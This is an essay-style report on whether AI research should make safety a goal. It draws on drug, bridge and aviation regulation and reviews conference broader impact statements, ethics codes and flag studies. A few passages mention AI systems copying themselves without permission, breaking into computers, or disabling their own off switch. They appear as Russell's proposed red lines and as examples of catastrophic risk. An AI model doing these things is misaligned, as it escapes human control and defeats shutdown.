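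Someone who wants to leave safety to outside regulation can cite all this as evidence that fields become careful when the law makes them. Russell's supporters can reply that the law worked by changing what engineers count as competence. Today a student whose beam fails the load check has got the exercise wrong, even with no inspector enforcing the standard. I find this reply convincing for structural engineering, but it gives no reason to expect that AI researchers would come to see safety as part of competence without legal pressure.

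### Drugs before and after thalidomide

In *Embracing Critical Voices*, Matthews argues that computing should follow civil engineering and medicine, which require strong evidence of safety in advance. In American medicine, that requirement comes mostly from two laws. In 1937 a company in Tennessee dissolved an antibacterial drug in diethylene glycol, a poison, and sold it without testing whether it was toxic. More than 100 people died. Selling an untested drug was legal, so the government had to prosecute the company for calling the product an "elixir" when it contained no alcohol. The next year Congress passed the first of these laws, which required companies to show that a new drug was safe before they sold it.

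Thalidomide went on sale in West Germany in 1957 as a sedative, and many pregnant women took it for nausea. By the time the maker withdrew it there in November 1961, it had damaged the limbs and organs of thousands of unborn children worldwide, probably more than 10,000. Few of them were American, because Frances Kelsey of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) kept asking the company that wanted to sell it for better evidence. Under the law then, an application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected in time. In 1962 Congress required the FDA to approve a drug before it could be sold, and required companies to prove that the drug works. American law thus began requiring evidence of safety in 1938 and evidence of benefit 24 years later, although the disaster that prompted the later requirement was a failure of safety.

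The way doctors judge treatments is the part of medicine closest to what Russell wants. In the 1980s, doctors gave the drugs encainide and flecainide to people who had survived heart attacks, because the drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats that often come before sudden death. A large trial then compared the drugs with a placebo over an average of ten months. Of the 755 patients on the drugs, 63 died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 on the placebo (3.5%). The drugs had done well on the measure doctors were using, but they were killing patients, and cardiologists treated this as a medical failure rather than a separate ethical problem.

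The trial, however, was excellent research, even though it found harm. Medicine requires that treatments help patients and that studies produce sound evidence. The law makes the same distinction. A company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, but a chemist can publish the structure of a new molecule without showing that it is safe to swallow.

### Is machine learning a science or a branch of engineering?

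Whether a machine learning paper is more like the drug or more like the trial depends on what kind of field machine learning is. Physicists and mathematicians do not judge a measurement of the neutron's lifetime or a theorem about primes by whether it benefits anyone. If machine learning is a science of that sort, the comparison with bridges fails at its second step.

AI researchers have argued about this. At NeurIPS in December 2017, Ali Rahimi, then at Google, said in a prize lecture that machine learning had become alchemy because its methods often worked but nobody knew why. He thought this was acceptable for sharing photographs but not for health care. Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, objected that useful inventions usually come before the theory, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. LeCun was defending the field against a charge of bad science, but his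 defense makes it look more like engineering, and many early steam boilers exploded. Russell agrees with Rahimi that the methods are poorly understood. When CNN asked him in 2023 whether anyone knows how large language models work, he answered, "To a first approximation? No," and added that he could explain how to make one.

AI research is plainly both science and engineering. A proof that an algorithm converges is mathematics, and an experiment on why models memorize their training data is science. The face recognition paper is engineering because it presents a method for people to use and recommends it by its score, though the method is more like a new steel than a finished bridge. Nobody expects a metallurgist to know where every girder will go, but a paper that reported a steel's average strength and left out that it turns brittle in the cold would be a bad paper. By the same standard,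 the face recognition group should tell readers when the model fails and on whose faces, but it isn't obvious that the group must also judge whether the police should use it.

Lanier, who worried more about killer drones than about the software steering them, would put the duty further from the laboratory. He thinks it would be ridiculous to tell anyone not to study a technique. Russell's demands on developers also mostly concern products. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell wants the same "proof of safety" from AI as from other high-stakes technologies, and wants developers to provide it before deployment. The drug law of 1938 required roughly the same of drug makers. Such a rule would leave the standards for research papers as they are, except where the paper and the product are nearly the same, as when a laboratory publishes a trained model that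 anyone can download.

### One function or many

A bridge has an agreed function. Its designer can list the traffic, wind and ice it must bear, and the client, the public and the courts will mostly accept the list. By contrast, the same general-purpose AI model may be used to draft a contract and to advise a patient. Einarsson, Azzo and Hammond conclude from this breadth of uses, in *Toward a Safety Science in Artificial Intelligence*, that the field must first define what it means for an AI system to be safe.

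Drug regulation offers a partial solution, since the FDA approves a drug for specific conditions rather than as "safe" in general. A regulator could similarly approve a model for reading X-rays but not for giving legal advice. However, doctors may prescribe drugs for unapproved conditions, and users would use models for unapproved purposes far more often.

Russell (2024), in *AI: What If We Succeed?*, concedes that "safe" is too general a property to define, and proposes "red lines" instead. Developers would have to show that their systems will not, for instance, copy themselves without permission, break into other computers or help terrorists build biological weapons. This is more practical than proving that a system is beneficial, but a list of forbidden acts only sets limits and doesn't give research a goal. Russell still wants that goal. In the same talk, he calls it a trap to speak of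 "making AI safe", as if the systems had arrived on an alien spaceship and someone else had to tame them, and says that AI as a whole has to become more like aviation and nuclear power.

### Jet engines

LeCun accepts the comparison with aviation but draws the opposite lesson from it. In May 2024 he wrote that urgently calling for ways to control superhuman AI was like demanding, in 1925, safe ways to fly hundreds of passengers across oceans at nearly the speed of sound. Nobody could have made such jets safe before the turbojet existed. He wrote that they became safe through decades of careful engineering and gradual refinement, without a magic recipe. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* likewise argues that people can keep control of AI without drastic policies or technical breakthroughs.

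LeCun is right that aviation improved through refinement, but people died in the process. The first jet airliner, the British de Havilland Comet, entered service in 1952. Two Comets broke up in the air in early 1954, killing 56 people. Investigators recovered wreckage from the seabed, put another Comet's cabin in a water tank, and raised and lowered the pressure until the metal cracked from fatigue. Their findings made later airliners safer. Learning this way requires failures that are small enough to survive and clear enough to explain, and people who can ground the fleet.

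Critics of LeCun doubt that AI will meet those conditions. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares approve of justified risks and call mathematical proof an impossible standard in *Are you saying we need provably safe AI?*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. But they claim that a superintelligent system with drives only loosely related to its makers' intentions goes wrong by default. If so, the first crash would also be the last, and no one could learn from it. A much smaller failure could still set the field back severely. *What Will Be AI's Challenger Disaster?* (2025) notes that after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, no American nuclear plant received authorization to begin construction until 2012.

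LeCun's method therefore suits a phone that unlocks for the wrong face much better than a system that can disable its own off switch. His argument is also more about when to work on safety than whether to aim for it. The engineers who spent decades refining jet engines treated safety as part of their job, which is most of what Russell asks of AI researchers.

### What safety engineers find missing

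Safety engineers often think that AI researchers misunderstand safety engineering, partly because the researchers treat safety as a property of the model. Nancy Leveson of MIT has long argued that safety belongs to the whole system, including the people who run it, and that the system can fail even when every part does its job. NASA's Mars Polar Lander probably crashed in 1999 because its software mistook a jolt from the unfolding legs for a landing and shut off the engines. The sensors had detected the jolt correctly, and the software had followed its instructions. Similarly, an innocent person may go to jail because an officer treats a face recognition match as proof, even if the model performs exactly as its makers reported.

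Another complaint concerns testing. Suppose a system fails with probability p on each independent trial. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once n is about 3/p. If a face-recognition model makes no mistakes on 10,000 pairs of photographs, we can therefore be 95% confident only that its error rate is below about 0.03%. A search against 10,000 strangers could still return three innocent people. Aviation engineers aim for catastrophic failures rarer than one in a billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take about three billion hours, or 340,000 years, so they also have to argue from the design. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) describes the usual approach, in which engineers set safety requirements first and then gather evidence from tests, analysis and expert knowledge that the system meets them.

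Joshua Achiam, then a researcher at OpenAI, called the wholesale rejection of other fields' safety practices "one of the dumbest mistakes" that very smart people had ever made. He wanted hundreds of pages specifying how AI systems should behave and which errors were tolerable. *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* quotes him and defends the researchers he was attacking. Achiam's advice is good for a system with a definite job, but nobody knows what to specify for a general-purpose model, which is the same problem Parnas saw in missile defense.

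The older methods also depend on the machine staying the same after inspection. Robohub points out that aircraft autopilots do not learn. It considers the safety of learning systems a hard but not intractable problem, and expects that solving it would mean slower development and probably regulation. Some writers would make AI safety a branch of safety engineering, but *What Is AI Safety?* objects that this would exclude projects that belong in a field devoted to preventing harm from AI.

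Ignorance is a problem among safety engineers as well as AI companies. In 2024 a member of a mailing list for safety engineers complained that AI companies were ignoring 50 years of work on safety-critical systems. Ladkin (2024), in *Stuart Russell on AI Safety ... "I don't know"*, replied that carmakers and other engineering companies were also putting AI into such systems, and that colleagues with hardly any background in computer science were lecturing on how to make it safe. He compared them to people who explain how to build a compiler without knowing how to parse a formal language. Ladkin expects technical standards, backed by law, to govern AI in safety-related systems as they govern other software there. In January 2024, after years of work, the international standards bodies published their first technical report on the subject, but by his reading it described an architecture that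 AI-assisted control systems do not use.

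## Conferences ask authors about consequences, 2018 to 2021

Technical standards and drug laws apply to products, so researchers can publish a face recognition method without complying with them. But they do have to satisfy reviewers. In March 2018 twelve computer scientists proposed that reviewers require authors to discuss the harm their work might do.

### The side effects of computing

The twelve made their proposal in a blog post for ACM's Future of Computing Academy, later republished as a paper, *It's Time to Do Something* (Hecht, Wilcox and colleagues, 2021). They complained that when computer scientists write papers, grant applications and press releases, they justify their work by the good it will do and rarely mention the harm. For example, researchers who automate part of a job write about sparing people a tedious task and leave out the people who may lose their wages. Hecht and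 colleagues compared this to doctors writing only about a treatment's benefits and ignoring even serious side effects.

The comparison supports honesty, because authors who report only the favorable part of what they know write a worse paper. But doctors learn about a drug's side effects by giving it to people and recording what happens, as they did with flecainide. The inventors of a new algorithm have often tested it only on benchmarks, so they have to guess its side effects.

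Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to insist that papers and grant proposals "rigorously consider all reasonable broader impacts, both positive and negative". As a first test of what is reasonable, they suggested that authors address any relevant harm that the media had covered widely. Authors would have to support this discussion with references, and could put it in a section near the end of the paper. In many fields, reviewers could begin requiring this with the next paper they reviewed, citing their post as justification.

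They proposed that reviewers reject a paper if its authors hid its effects, but not because the research was harmful. They expected honest statements to show that some computing research does more harm than good, and they thought conferences should publish it anyway. In one of their examples, a paper uses people's social media posts to predict illness and does not mention privacy or insurance. Reviewers would reject it, but it could pass once its authors discussed those risks rigorously, even if they never showed that the benefits were greater.

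The proposal was stricter about funding and careers. Hecht and colleagues wanted reviewers to be very critical of grant proposals likely to do net harm, since the taxpayers who would suffer are also paying for the work. They also thought that researchers who repeatedly choose antisocial projects should, like plagiarists, find it harder to get a job or tenure, however rigorous their research is.

### The NeurIPS rule

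In 2020, NeurIPS adopted much of this idea and recommended the post to its authors. Its *2023 Ethics Guidelines for Reviewers* still quote the post's warning that researchers can no longer simply assume their work will do more good than harm.

According to NeurIPS's *Reviewer Guidelines* (2020), authors had to write a statement of their work's potential broader impact, including "its ethical aspects and future societal consequences", and to cover both good and bad outcomes. Before then, NeurIPS did not require authors to discuss their work's effects on society.

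The organizers made the rule easy to satisfy. NeurIPS (2020) told authors they could write that the discussion was "not applicable" if their work was very theoretical, or so general that they foresaw no particular application. The statement did not count towards the eight-page limit, and the organizers promised not to reject a paper solely because of it. They also supplied sentences about positive and negative effects for authors to complete.

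Reviewers now also had to say whether the authors had adequately addressed the broader impact and whether the paper raised ethical concerns, for instance because its data would reinforce unfair bias or because its main purpose was to injure people. The guidelines told reviewers to keep their answer about ethical concerns separate from their rating of the paper. The organizers sent papers that had strong technical reviews but also an ethics flag to a pool of 22 reviewers with expertise in fields such as AI policy and fairness.

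Only 13 papers got that far. NeurIPS, which published about 1,900 papers that year, rejected four of the 13 and accepted seven on condition that the authors made changes, such as discussing the risks more clearly or removing a problematic dataset. In *The Ethics Board* (2021), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, a theoretical computer scientist accepted that there might have been good reasons for the four rejections. But he thought it was hard to distinguish such reasons from rejecting papers "because you don't like the outcome or the questions they ask". Outsiders could not tell whether NeurIPS had done that, because the organizers' summary did not give their criteria.

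Researchers began arguing about the rule as soon as NeurIPS announced it. According to VentureBeat's *NeurIPS requires AI researchers to account for societal impact* (2020), Roger Grosse of the Vector Institute in Toronto thought the rule would trivialize important issues, and that people who specialize in the effects of AI should study them. He suggested asking the conference's corporate sponsors for statements about their own impact. Deborah Raji of the AI Now Institute replied that researchers who leave the subject to specialists misunderstand their responsibility. She argued that companies turn AI research into products so quickly that authors need to consider early how people will use their work.

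Joe Redmon, who created a widely used system for detecting objects in video, said he had given up computer vision research because of the harm it might do. He added that hardly any face recognition research would get published if people took its broader impact seriously. NeurIPS asked face recognition researchers only to write about the consequences of their work, but his claim may be true of a conference that judged papers by their consequences.

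### What authors wrote

In *AI Ethics Statements*, Ashurst, Hine and colleagues (2021) collected the statements from all 1,898 papers in the 2020 proceedings. The statements averaged 169 words, or about seven sentences. Half had 138 words or fewer, and the shortest was "Not applicable".

About 10% of the papers, 185 in all, effectively opted out. Ashurst and colleagues counted every statement of more than 60 words as a real attempt and read the 361 shorter ones to decide. They found 74 of these ambiguous, so the exact figure depends partly on their judgment. Theorists opted out far more often than people working on applications:

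| Main subject of the paper | Opted out | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Theory | 25% | 117 |
| Optimization | 24% | 118 |
| Applications | 2% | 203 |
| Social aspects of machine learning | 1% | 211 |

Three-quarters of the theory papers therefore had some kind of statement, although NeurIPS had told their authors they might not need one. Some authors wrote only about effects on their technical field, so having a statement doesn't mean that the theorists had considered effects on society.

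Authors wrote most about problems that AI researchers already discussed among themselves. Privacy, bias, fairness, robustness and safety were all among the most common words about society. "Surveillance" appeared 79 times, or about once in every 24 statements. Ashurst and colleagues cite another team that closely read a sample of 300 statements and found that about 24% discussed bias, 21% robustness and reliability, 19% privacy, 10% the environment and 6% labor. Few statements discussed labor even though job losses had been one of Hecht and colleagues' main examples, so many authors probably did not look much further than the subjects they knew.

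Authors also wrote more about benefits than about harm. The statements contained an average of 4.6 synonyms of "positive" and 3.6 of "negative", which Ashurst and colleagues call a crude measure. It misses benefits described in other words, such as a claim that a method could help hospitals. Some authors left harm out or denied that there would be any.

The longest statement by far, at 4,337 words, accompanied OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, a predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. Some of its authors had worked mainly on analyzing misuse and bias. They warned, among other things, that people might use such models to write fraudulent academic essays, which students were doing in large numbers within three years. So authors can sometimes foresee the effects of even a very general technology. But the warning did not slow the work. OpenAI was already selling access to the model and went on to build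 better ones, and the paper won one of the conference's best paper awards.

### Attackers and defenders

*Adversarial for Good?* (Albert, Delano and colleagues, 2021) examined whether authors questioned the purpose of their work, which counting words does not show. It covered adversarial machine learning, which studies how people can trick or sabotage AI systems and how to stop them. For example, somebody might wear patterned glasses that make a face recognition model mistake them for someone else. Albert and colleagues searched the titles of the accepted papers for words such as "attack" and "robust", then read the results and removed irrelevant ones. This left 91 papers, 88 of which had impact statements. At least two of the researchers read each statement and settled any differences by discussion.

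In 58 of the 88 statements, the authors mainly repeated their conclusions or their plans for future work. Only 45 discussed any negative effect, most often that criminals or other attackers might use the published methods. In five, the authors considered whether they had done anything wrong in the research itself.

In 62 statements, the authors treated making AI systems harder to fool as good in itself, whatever the systems were for. But making a police camera's software more robust helps the police and harms a demonstrator who wears the patterned glasses to avoid the camera. Very few of the statements mentioned this possibility. Albert and colleagues want researchers to develop attacks that protect people from surveillance, so they were looking for this omission, and other readers might have classified some statements differently. About half of the statements mentioned no harm at all, a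 simpler finding that a reader without that aim could check.

### Two hours or less

*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an anonymous online survey about how researchers had written their broader impact statements. The survey got 50 responses, 37 of them from people who had submitted a paper to NeurIPS. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on the statement, and 84% of the submitters had written it without help from anyone but their co-authors. More than three-quarters of the submitters believed their statement had not affected the decision on their paper.

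Some respondents said their theoretical work was so far from any application that they could only speculate. One wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others did not feel qualified to write the statement, or saw it as another burden on people who already had too much to do. But some supporters of the rule said thinking about their work's effects was the most valuable part. Overall, 56% disagreed that "broader impact" was the right way to frame the requirement.

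Abuhamad and Rheault recruited people through social media, email lists and chat groups, so their respondents may have had stronger opinions than most authors. The survey included only 37 submitters, so each one accounts for almost three percentage points. Still, its results fit the short statements in the proceedings, since authors who expect nobody to use what they write are unlikely to spend long on it.

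### Training, foresight and ritual

Prunkl, Ashurst and colleagues considered the objections to the rule in detail in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* (2021). Several of them had helped write an unofficial guide for NeurIPS authors, so they had reason to want the rule to work, but they still thought its success was "by no means guaranteed".

Prunkl and colleagues largely accept that computer scientists lack the training to predict effects on society. They point out that few people would ask an ethicist to judge whether a computer can calculate a given measure of fairness. They also describe a British trial in which nanoscience researchers had to list the risks of their projects when applying for grants. Hardly any listed effects on the environment, and none listed future effects on society. Most wrote about minor matters such as laboratory safety, and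 in interviews they said they felt "out of their depth". The applicants who did better had brought in specialists from other fields. Prunkl and colleagues therefore recommend clear guidance, examples, training and access to experts. These measures would help, but doctoral students will have trouble finding experts in other fields in the week before a deadline.

Another objection is that nobody can foresee the effects of basic research. Boyarskaya, Olteanu and Crawford (2020), in *Overcoming Failures of Imagination in AI Infused System Development and Deployment*, likewise call predicting harm "by no means trivial". Prunkl and colleagues reply that AI researchers are well placed to foresee likely applications and technical weaknesses. The face recognition group may not know how a city will use its cameras in ten years, but it can test whether the model makes more mistakes in poor light or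 on darker skin.

Hecht and colleagues answered more sharply that authors already make predictions whenever they claim their work will help society, so they cannot call prediction impossible only when asked about harm. This argument is convincing for authors who promise safer streets, but it doesn't apply to a theorist who proves that an algorithm converges and makes no claims about how people will use it.

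Critics, including Prunkl and colleagues, also feared that authors would come to treat the statement as a ritual. Prunkl and colleagues note that Britain's main research funder dropped a separate impact section from its applications because it wanted applicants to consider impact throughout the project. Hecht and colleagues had argued that even boilerplate would be better than nothing, but Prunkl and colleagues think a poor statement can give readers a false sense of security. To make authors take the task seriously, they suggest awarding prizes for good statements, encouraging people to cite them, and making them a proper part of peer review. They admit that the instructions are hard to get right, since detailed ones may produce boilerplate and vague ones may produce poor statements. The adversarial papers suggest that the critics were right to worry, since even in the first year two-thirds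 of the statements mostly repeated the paper's conclusions.

NeurIPS authors wrote their statements after finishing the research, and better instructions would not fix that timing. By then, the face recognition group would already have trained its model, and the student would need the publication. Prunkl and colleagues point out that funders and the boards that approve experiments on people usually step in before the research starts, when the plan is still easy to change.

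### Describing harm and preventing it

A duty to write about consequences is weaker than a duty to produce good ones because researchers can fulfill it completely without changing their research. Suppose the face recognition group explains in its statement that the police could use the model to identify demonstrators, estimates how many innocent people each search would return, and cites wrongful arrests. The group has then done everything the statement rule required, but if it also publishes the model, the police can download it the next day. Conversely, another group might write "not applicable" for a method that later helps doctors find tumors.

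In 2020, NeurIPS already treated safety as a limit on research, since ethics reviewers could block a few papers. But nobody rated a paper higher because it would leave people better off.

A stronger duty could also make the statements less honest. Under the 2020 rule, the face recognition group could admit that its model might harm demonstrators without lowering its score. If reviewers marked papers down for probable harm, the group would have reason to write about lost children instead. Prunkl and colleagues already worry that researchers and their employers play down risks for fear of legal or political trouble. A conference that wanted to reward benefit would therefore have to check authors' claims, and in 2020 NeurIPS had far too few people to do that. It received more than 9,000 submissions and had 22 ethics reviewers, so even one ethics review per submission would have meant more than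 400 reviews for each of them.

A post on Andrew Gelman's blog, *The NeurIPS 2020 broader impacts experiment* (2020), called the rule an experiment, but the rule had no control group and did not test the stronger duty. It therefore cannot settle whether Bernal or Polanyi was right about what happens when a field rewards benefit, though it does provide some evidence about what a stronger duty would require. Most authors wrote something about the effects of their work, and 80% of the statements contained at least one synonym of "negative", so it is hard to argue that researchers have nothing to say about harm. Authors also made little effort when they expected no reward, which suggests that a stronger duty would have to affect which papers get accepted or who gets hired.

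The statements do not show whether anyone gave up a harmful project or started a more useful one. Finding out would require comparing authors' work before and after the rule, preferably also against the work of similar researchers who published elsewhere. One year was probably too short for such a change to show up. In 2021, after surveying authors, the new NeurIPS chairs replaced the separate statement with a checklist question about negative effects. Any discussion of those effects now counted towards the page limit. The chairs allowed an extra page for it, but authors could use that page for more results.

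## Whether ethics review changes research, 2021 to 2026

In 2020, NeurIPS required authors to write a paragraph about the consequences of their work, which is much easier than replacing a dataset or dropping a project. Since 2021, the conferences have relied more on ethics flags, and there is now some evidence of what authors do after a reviewer flags their paper.

### The rules in force

When the 2021 NeurIPS chairs replaced the impact statement with a checklist question, they also issued ethics guidelines covering research practice as well as effects on society. For example, NeurIPS (2021) asked authors to comment on whether their data contained personal information or might reinforce bias against people of a particular race, gender or sexuality. The guidelines later became a Code of Ethics.

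Most of the code lists dangers that authors should think about or disclose, such as whether people could foreseeably use their technology to injure or defraud others. It forbids much less. In 2026 NeurIPS does not accept research whose primary goal is to make weapons more lethal, and it prohibits circulating work that facilitates illegal activity. It strongly discourages, but does not ban, work that people could use to deny others their rights to privacy or free speech. The face recognition paper fits that description fairly well.

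What authors have to write depends on the conference:

| Conference | What authors must write about effects on society | Does a discussion count towards the page limit? |
|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2026 | A checklist answer with a reason; a discussion in the paper is optional | Yes |
| ICML 2026 | An impact statement, for which a stock text may be enough | No |
| ICLR 2027 (papers due in September 2026) | Nothing; an ethics statement of up to one page is optional | No |

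ICML supplies the stock text itself, and authors may use it verbatim if the consequences of their work are the familiar ones of advancing machine learning. In it, authors state that there are many potential consequences, "none of which we feel must be specifically highlighted here". ICML encourages authors to check whether they have more to say, since ethics reviewers will see the statement if somebody flags the paper. ICLR requires all authors to read its code of ethics and promise to follow it. It recommends, but does not require, an ethics statement for papers that raise ethical questions. Every paper must also include a statement about the authors' use of AI tools.

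According to ICML's *Research Ethics*, authors should make a reasonable effort to identify risks directly associated with their methods, data or application. They need not deal comprehensively with risks from other people's speculative uses of a general-purpose method. The face recognition group could hardly rely on this exemption, because identifying people is the purpose of its model.

Reviewers at all three conferences can flag a paper. At NeurIPS they choose from a list of major concerns that includes "Human rights (including surveillance)". NeurIPS asks them not to lower the paper's score while they wait for the ethics review. If the violation is clear, they should skip that review and tell the area chair, who may reject the paper or just ask for revisions. One of the handbook's examples is a paper that fails to discuss the dual-use implications of its method, so a few added sentences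 can be enough to fix the problem.

### Can a conference reject a paper for its likely effects?

Ethics review can change research, at least at NeurIPS and ICML. In extreme cases, both conferences let their program chairs reject a paper on ethical grounds, "regardless of scientific quality or contribution".

The NeurIPS chairs seldom reject papers on ethical grounds. After rejecting four in 2020, they rejected one in 2021 and accepted a few others on condition that the authors made changes. In 2022, the conference received roughly 10,000 submissions, and ethics reviewers confirmed problems in 31. NeurIPS (2022) classed two as minor and 25 as serious. The other four had problems severe enough for the ethics chairs to recommend rejection or conditional acceptance.

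It is hard to tell whether a conference has ever rejected a sound paper because of what people would do with it. Ethics reviewers in 2022 spent much of their time on datasets, including whether people had consented to the use of their data and whether a dataset's creators had since withdrawn it. Rejecting a face recognition paper because its photographs were taken without permission enforces a limit on research, whereas rejecting it because people could use it against demonstrators would come close to making safety a goal of the field. Outsiders usually cannot tell these cases apart. NeurIPS doesn't publicly label flagged papers, and it lets authors decide whether to publish the ethics reviews of their accepted papers.

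### Foundational research

On the NeurIPS checklist, authors answer yes, no or not applicable to whether their paper discusses both positive and negative effects on society, and give a reason. In its guidance, NeurIPS says it expects many papers to be foundational and not tied to a particular application. It tells authors to point out any direct path to a harmful use, but they need not mention, for example, that a generic algorithm for training neural networks could help people make deepfakes faster.

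Many authors use this wording. *Achieving Directional-Stationarity from a Single Random Direction Step* (2026) describes itself in its checklist as "foundational optimization theory" and offers to add a discussion if the conference requires one. *The Locality Trade-off in Masked Patch Self-Distillation* (2026), an analysis of image models, answers no because the work is "foundational and diagnostic". *GatedLinear* (2026) presents a forecasting method and says that the method's benefits and risks depend mainly on where people use it. Authors gave much the same reasons in 2025.

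Some answers mention only benefits, a habit that Hecht and colleagues complained about in 2018. *Does This Gradient Spark Joy?* (2026) describes its method as good for the environment because it reduces the computing needed for training, and identifies no direct path to harm beyond that of any gain in efficiency. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) acknowledges that it discusses how the work could reduce p-hacking, the practice of reanalyzing data until a result looks significant, but does not address negative effects. Others do more than they have to. *Learning Biological Hierarchies in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), for example, has a detailed impact statement in an appendix.

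A handful of papers can't show how common each answer is. None of these authors broke a rule, and NeurIPS tells reviewers that answering "no" is typically not a reason to reject a paper. Each answer is also reasonable on its own. But if researchers can truthfully call each paper foundational, nobody has to write about where the whole research programme leads.

### Music papers

AI music conferences have tried both optional and compulsory ethics statements, which allows a small comparison. *Ethics Statements in AI Music Papers* (Barnett, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025) first examines the 2024 conference of the International Society for Music Information Retrieval (ISMIR), which gave authors an optional extra page for ethics. Only 37 of 133 papers included a statement. Six of those statements only reported that an ethics board had approved the study, and two others also did not discuss ethical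 implications. The remaining 29 papers, 22% of the total, discussed what the work might do. The 37 statements averaged 169 words, the same as the compulsory NeurIPS statements of 2020.

NIME, a conference on new musical instruments, requires an ethics statement. Barnett and colleagues found 50 papers involving AI in its 2024 and 2025 proceedings, and 49 had one. The requirement produced more statements, but most authors wrote only a paragraph about funding, conflicts of interest and consent, because NIME's instructions mention those topics.

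Barnett and colleagues also read 25 prominent papers on generating music, 20 of which had at least one author from industry. Thirteen had an ethics statement. Only two of those 13 statements discussed copyright infringement, compared with 13 of the 29 useful statements at ISMIR, and none of the 25 papers mentioned the environment. Some researchers used the statement to defend themselves. One team had collected about 50,000 songs from Spotify and argued that the law exempted this from copyright infringement. Company researchers may have legal reasons to avoid discussing copyright, which is a problem for any rule that relies on authors to report their own possible violations.

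Barnett and colleagues decided for themselves which statements were useful, and one of the models they recommend comes from a paper two of them co-wrote. Their count of authors who wrote any statement does not depend on such judgments. They want music conferences to require a full-page statement and collect it a week before the paper is due, so that authors do not write it at the last minute. They also want NeurIPS to reconsider its checklist, which they think leads researchers to see ethics as bureaucracy.

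### What authors did after a flag

Statements and checklists show what authors say about their research. In *Governing AI Research Through Peer Review*, Nishi, Laprevotte and colleagues (2026) studied whether ethics review changes the research itself by following flagged papers after ICLR rejected them. They chose ICLR because it publishes all submissions and reviews, including those of rejected papers.

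The dataset covers 47,893 ICLR submissions from 2021 to 2026 and their 185,194 reviews. At least one reviewer flagged 2,498 of the papers for ethics review. The flags are public only from 2022, and they rose from 107 that year to 1,100 in 2026. Much of this increase reflects the growth of the conference, from roughly 3,400 submissions in 2022 to about 19,500 in 2026. The 2026 total is implied by the 5,355 papers accepted, which were 27.4% of submissions (ICLR, 2026). The share of papers with a flag also rose, from about 3% to almost 6%.

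Of the flagged papers, 1,857 were rejected by ICLR or withdrawn by their authors. Nishi and colleagues searched a database of scholarly works for later versions. Authors often change the title, abstract or even co-authors, so the search produced 6,618 candidates. The team narrowed these to the 601 best matches, read each pair and kept the 446 pairs that were plainly the same project.

They then located the reviewer's concern and compared the relevant parts of the two versions. Suppose a reviewer had flagged the face recognition paper because the group took photographs of people without asking them. If the group sent the same paper to another conference, the coders would record no observable change. If it added a paragraph admitting the problem, they would record a mainly rhetorical change. Getting consent would count as a change of procedure, and training the model on different photographs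 as a change of method. The results were:

| Change after the flag | Papers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| No observable change | 217 | 49% |
| Mainly rhetorical | 153 | 34% |
| Procedures and methods | 57 | 13% |
| Mainly procedures | 14 | 3% |
| Mainly methods | 5 | 1% |

The authors left the research as it was in 370 cases, or 83%. In the other 76, they made changes such as removing names from data, adding a safety test or restricting who could download a dataset.

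Nishi and colleagues also read the full review histories of 25 papers. Authors often answered ethical criticism at length and even conceded part of it, and reviewers could still raise their scores. Some of those concessions were missing from the next version of the paper. In most cases only one of the three to five reviewers had raised the concern, so the authors could reasonably hope that the next reviewers would not. If each reviewer has a one in four chance of raising a problem, a new panel of three has a (3/4)³, or about 42%, chance of missing it.

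The team invited researchers from all 25 projects to an interview, and three accepted. One described the resubmitted paper as "mostly similar", with an extra table and more metrics, and thought reviews were mostly there "to filter out papers". Another called several concerns "fair points" but thought the main criticism was about presentation. The researchers on that project cut the disputed part, rewrote the introduction for computer scientists and recruited 5,000 people to label more data. The third, who had rewritten the introduction and abstract but left the methods and results nearly unchanged, compared review to a "coin flip". That is only a slight exaggeration, since two NeurIPS committees have disagreed about half of the accepted papers.

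### How much the 83% proves

The 83% figure depends partly on what one expects a flag to do. Some flags are mistakes, and authors who ignore them have done nothing wrong. ACL Rolling Review's *ACL ARR Ethics Review Flagging Guidelines*, written for reviewers in computational linguistics, say that a substantial number of papers get a flag merely because a section is missing. In six of the 25 cases that Nishi and colleagues read closely, the authors already had relevant safeguards. When a reviewer objects that a paper doesn't discuss its dangers, authors who add a discussion have done what the reviewer asked, though the coders would call the change rhetorical.

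Flags may achieve even less than the 17% suggests, because authors revise most rejected papers, and some of the 76 would probably have added a test or a consent form without any flag. To find out, the team would have needed to compare flagged papers with similar unflagged ones.

The biggest gap in the study is that Nishi and colleagues found no later version of 1,411 of the 1,857 rejected or withdrawn papers. Some authors may have abandoned a project because of the flag, which is the strongest effect ethics review could have, and Nishi and colleagues acknowledge that they would have missed it. If this happened to one in ten of the 1,411, the share of projects that authors changed or gave up would rise from 17% to 37% of those whose fate we know. Nobody has measured the real number, but authors drop rejected papers for many reasons, such as a rival publishing first, and a single reviewer's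 ethical worry is probably seldom the main one.

The study also leaves out the remaining 641 flagged papers, most of which ICLR presumably accepted. Their authors may have made changes while the conference could still require them. Public reviews don't record how many researchers avoided a project because they expected trouble. Nishi and colleagues do show that authors who continue with a rejected project rarely redo the part the reviewer objected to. By then they have collected the data and run the experiments, and redoing that work takes far more effort than submitting to another conference.

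### Review before the research starts

Stanford University has tried starting ethics review earlier. *Ethics and Society Review of Artificial Intelligence Research* (2021) describes a process that begins before researchers have settled on their data, models and tests. The university boards that approve experiments on people also act early, but their job is to protect the participants. Under American federal rules, they should not consider the long-range effects of applying knowledge gained from the research. A board might check that everyone photographed for a face recognition dataset had consented, without considering the people police will later search for with the technology.

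Stanford's Ethics and Society Review fills this gap by withholding grant money until researchers complete the review. Applicants to a participating grant program must also describe the risks their project poses to society and say how they will reduce them. A panel of professors from several disciplines comments on the plan and can ask for changes. In its first year, the panel reviewed 41 proposals from the university's main AI grant program. Its most common concerns included harm to minority groups, dual use and datasets that left some people out.

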